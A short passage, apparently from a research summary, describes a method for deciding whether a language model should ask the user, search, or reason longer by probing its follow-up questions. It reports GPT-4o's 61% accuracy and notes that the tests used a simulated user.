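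Liu, Peng and colleagues improved the results by having the model first write a follow-up question, then checking whether that question has a single answer. For "Which city do you mean?", they supply a possible answer, such as New York, and ask the model for a different one. The model can easily suggest London, which indicates that only the user can answer the question. If the follow-up asks for a fact, the model tends to repeat the supplied answer, which indicates that it should search. A follow-up that only rephrases the original question suggests that the model needs to reason for longer.

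With this method, GPT-4o identified the cause in 61% of cases. In the rest, it chose the wrong remedy, which can mean asking a user to clarify a question that was already clear. GPT-4o also simulated the user in these tests, so they don't measure how many unnecessary questions a real user would tolerate.
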